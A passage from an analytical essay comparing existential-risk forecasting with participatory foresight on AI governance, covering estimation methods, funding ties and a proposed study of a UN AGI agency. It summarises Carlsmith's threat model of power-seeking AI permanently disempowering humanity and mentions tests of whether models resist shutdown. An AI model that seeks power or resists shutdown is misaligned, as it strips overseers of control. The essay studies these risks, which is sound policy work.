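A review also tends to be late, because researchers have to run a study, publish it and wait for the next edition, while companies release new systems every few months. The writers use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. For developments up to 2030, they had to consider paths in which progress slows, continues or accelerates, which is close to scenario writing.

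### Probabilities and models of harm

Existential-risk researchers disagree about how to estimate the probability of extinction. In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, evaluated ten methods, ranging from personal opinion and surveys to detailed models. They judged each on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources could use it, and its value for communication and policy. They found that no single method was best, and that researchers often kept citing figures from poor applications of a method when better applications were available.

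The risk analyst Seth Baum replied that the easiest methods generally produce the worst results, so better estimates take more work. He added that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. If a safeguard is cheap and would help under any plausible estimate, refining the estimate is a waste of effort.

Researchers can argue from a model of how the harm would happen instead of asking for a single number. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had occurred.

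| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from humanity as a whole | 40% |
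| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, so the individual figures deserve little trust. The steps are more useful than the figures because someone who thinks the result absurd has to identify which step is wrong, and researchers can then look for evidence about it. For instance, Apollo's tests of whether models resist shutdown are relevant to the fourth step. But a list of steps can leave out other routes to disaster, such as a government using an obedient AGI to seize power.

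The Project's scenarios contain similar chains of events, though without probabilities. Its surveys collect opinions on remedies, but a high rating doesn't show which step in a chain a remedy would block. In comments the Project published, one participant, Boris Grozdanoff, put the chance of a "singularity event" within six years at 90 per cent. This was probably the boldest forecast in the survey, but the Project didn't ask the other participants for theirs, so readers can't tell how many others shared his view.

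A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of research could fit together. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would be:

superforecasters: 0.0038 × 0.1 × 8 billion ≈ 3 million

experts: 0.03 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 24 million

Either figure would justify a large effort, so the eightfold disagreement about the risk hardly matters here. The conclusion depends on the "tenth", which I assumed for the illustration.

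It does not come from any study. Existential-risk researchers have spent years estimating the first number in the calculation, while the Project has studied the institutions that would determine the second number but has not estimated it.

### Whose judgement counts

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built existential-risk research around its own values, including hopes for a vast technological future. They wanted researchers to keep those values separate from their risk estimates, and the public to have a say in how much risk to accept.

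The tournament gives their criticism some support. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has promoted and funded work on existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already consider extinction a serious danger are more likely to become experts in it. They could still be right, but their median forecast isn't an independent check on the movement's beliefs.

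In 2023, Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive today, already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. If they are right, governments can act on the warnings of existential-risk researchers without sharing their philosophy. Governments would still need the field's probability estimates, and Cremer and Kemp's question about who supplies them remains open.

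Adding more people doesn't automatically improve a forecast. The public sample in the tournament was much less accurate than the specialists. But being good at forecasting doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much danger Kenya should accept from a system built in California. The Project's network is better suited to that question, although only 3 per cent of its survey panel came from Africa.

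### The case for each approach

Unlike the Project, existential-risk researchers try to rank dangers, arguing that extinction is permanent while a country can recover from a recession. A ranking helps a government with a fixed budget choose which dangers to address. The researchers' numerical forecasts can also be checked against events. The tournament's forecasters now know that they underestimated AI, while scenario writers seldom find out so clearly whether they were right.

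Their rankings are far from settled, however. The philosopher Toby Ord considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as great an existential risk as nuclear war over the next century. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered diseases to cause extinction by 2100. The comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, but a minister would spend money very differently depending on which one they followed.

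Foresight work is most useful when nobody yet knows which question to ask. Participants in the Project's survey pointed out that using an off-switch could kill hospital patients, which no estimate of extinction risk would have revealed. A study of AI alone might also miss how problems interact. For example, a war over water could destroy the trust that an AI treaty needs. Finally, governments are more likely to ratify a treaty that their own experts helped to design.

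### Shared people, money and policies

The two communities overlap more than their methods suggest. Stuart Russell answered both 2023 surveys and sat on the UN panel with Bengio. Robert Trager, whose aviation model resembles the Project's licensing plan, also answered the Oxford survey. So did Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, where Helmer and his colleagues developed the Delphi method.

The two fields share some funders. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the Project's first phase, and the Project has applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to existential-risk research. Open Philanthropy, a US foundation, has supported both the Oxford centre and the Forecasting Research Institute, and it employed two respondents to the Oxford survey. When experts in both fields recommend the same policy, these links make their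 agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

Foresight studies and existential-risk research recommend many of the same policies. Both 2023 panels supported outside checks, strong security and ways to shut systems down. The two fields disagree mainly about who should act first and whether the UN can enforce anything, and neither survey was designed to settle either question.

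### One question studied by both methods

To find out whether a UN AGI Agency would make a serious accident less likely, the Project and the Forecasting Research Institute would first have to define both terms. They could define the agency as a body that certifies national licences and can inspect developers. A serious accident could be one in which an AI system acts without authorisation and causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage by 2040, as judged by a named group of investigators.

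The Project's Nodes would recruit diplomats, weapons inspectors, AI engineers and regulators from every region, and publish the number invited. In an open round, participants would describe how the agency might prevent an accident and how it might fail. Scenario writers would turn the main disagreements into short stories that differ in only one respect, such as whether China takes part.

The Institute would then ask for four probabilities. The figures here are invented.

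| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of a serious accident without an agency | 20% |
| Chance with an agency that both the United States and China join | 12% |
| Chance with an agency that at least one of them refuses to join | 19% |
| Chance that both join if the agency exists | 15% |

The expected reduction in risk is the benefit in each case, weighted by how likely that case is:

0.15 × (20 − 12) + 0.85 × (20 − 19) = 2.05 percentage points

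If the diplomats convinced everyone that the chance of both countries joining was 40 per cent, the reduction would rise to 3.8 points. If the engineers instead convinced everyone that inspections worked well enough to cut the risk to 8 per cent when both countries joined, it would rise only to 2.65 points. On these numbers, the panel should spend more time on what would get both countries to join and less on the details of inspection.

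Governments might create the agency because AI had become more dangerous. Accidents would then be more common in futures with an agency, even if the agency reduced the risk. The organisers could avoid this misleading comparison by asking participants to imagine two worlds that are identical until 2030, when a coin toss decides whether governments create the agency.

They should also test their own method. Half the participants could see only other people's reasons while the rest also saw the group average, which would show how much seeing the average shifts people's answers toward it. Half could answer in odds and half in percentages. Small mixed groups could talk by video, as one tournament participant had wanted. The organisers would publish every revision.

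Nobody can check the 2040 forecasts for years or ever see both worlds, so participants would also forecast whether, by the end of 2028, any country will require a licence to develop AGI, the UN's scientific panel will set up a working group on AGI, and the United States and China will let each other's experts inspect an AI laboratory. The organisers would compare these answers with a simple forecast that nothing changes, which has been hard to beat.

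The Nodes should separately ask how large a reduction in risk would justify letting foreign inspectors see a company's code. Because this is a matter of values, they should ask a much wider group, including members of the public, and report the answers by region. If respondents in most regions wanted a reduction of at least five percentage points and the forecasters expected two, the Project would have a reason to redesign the agency or to work first on an agreement between the United States and China.
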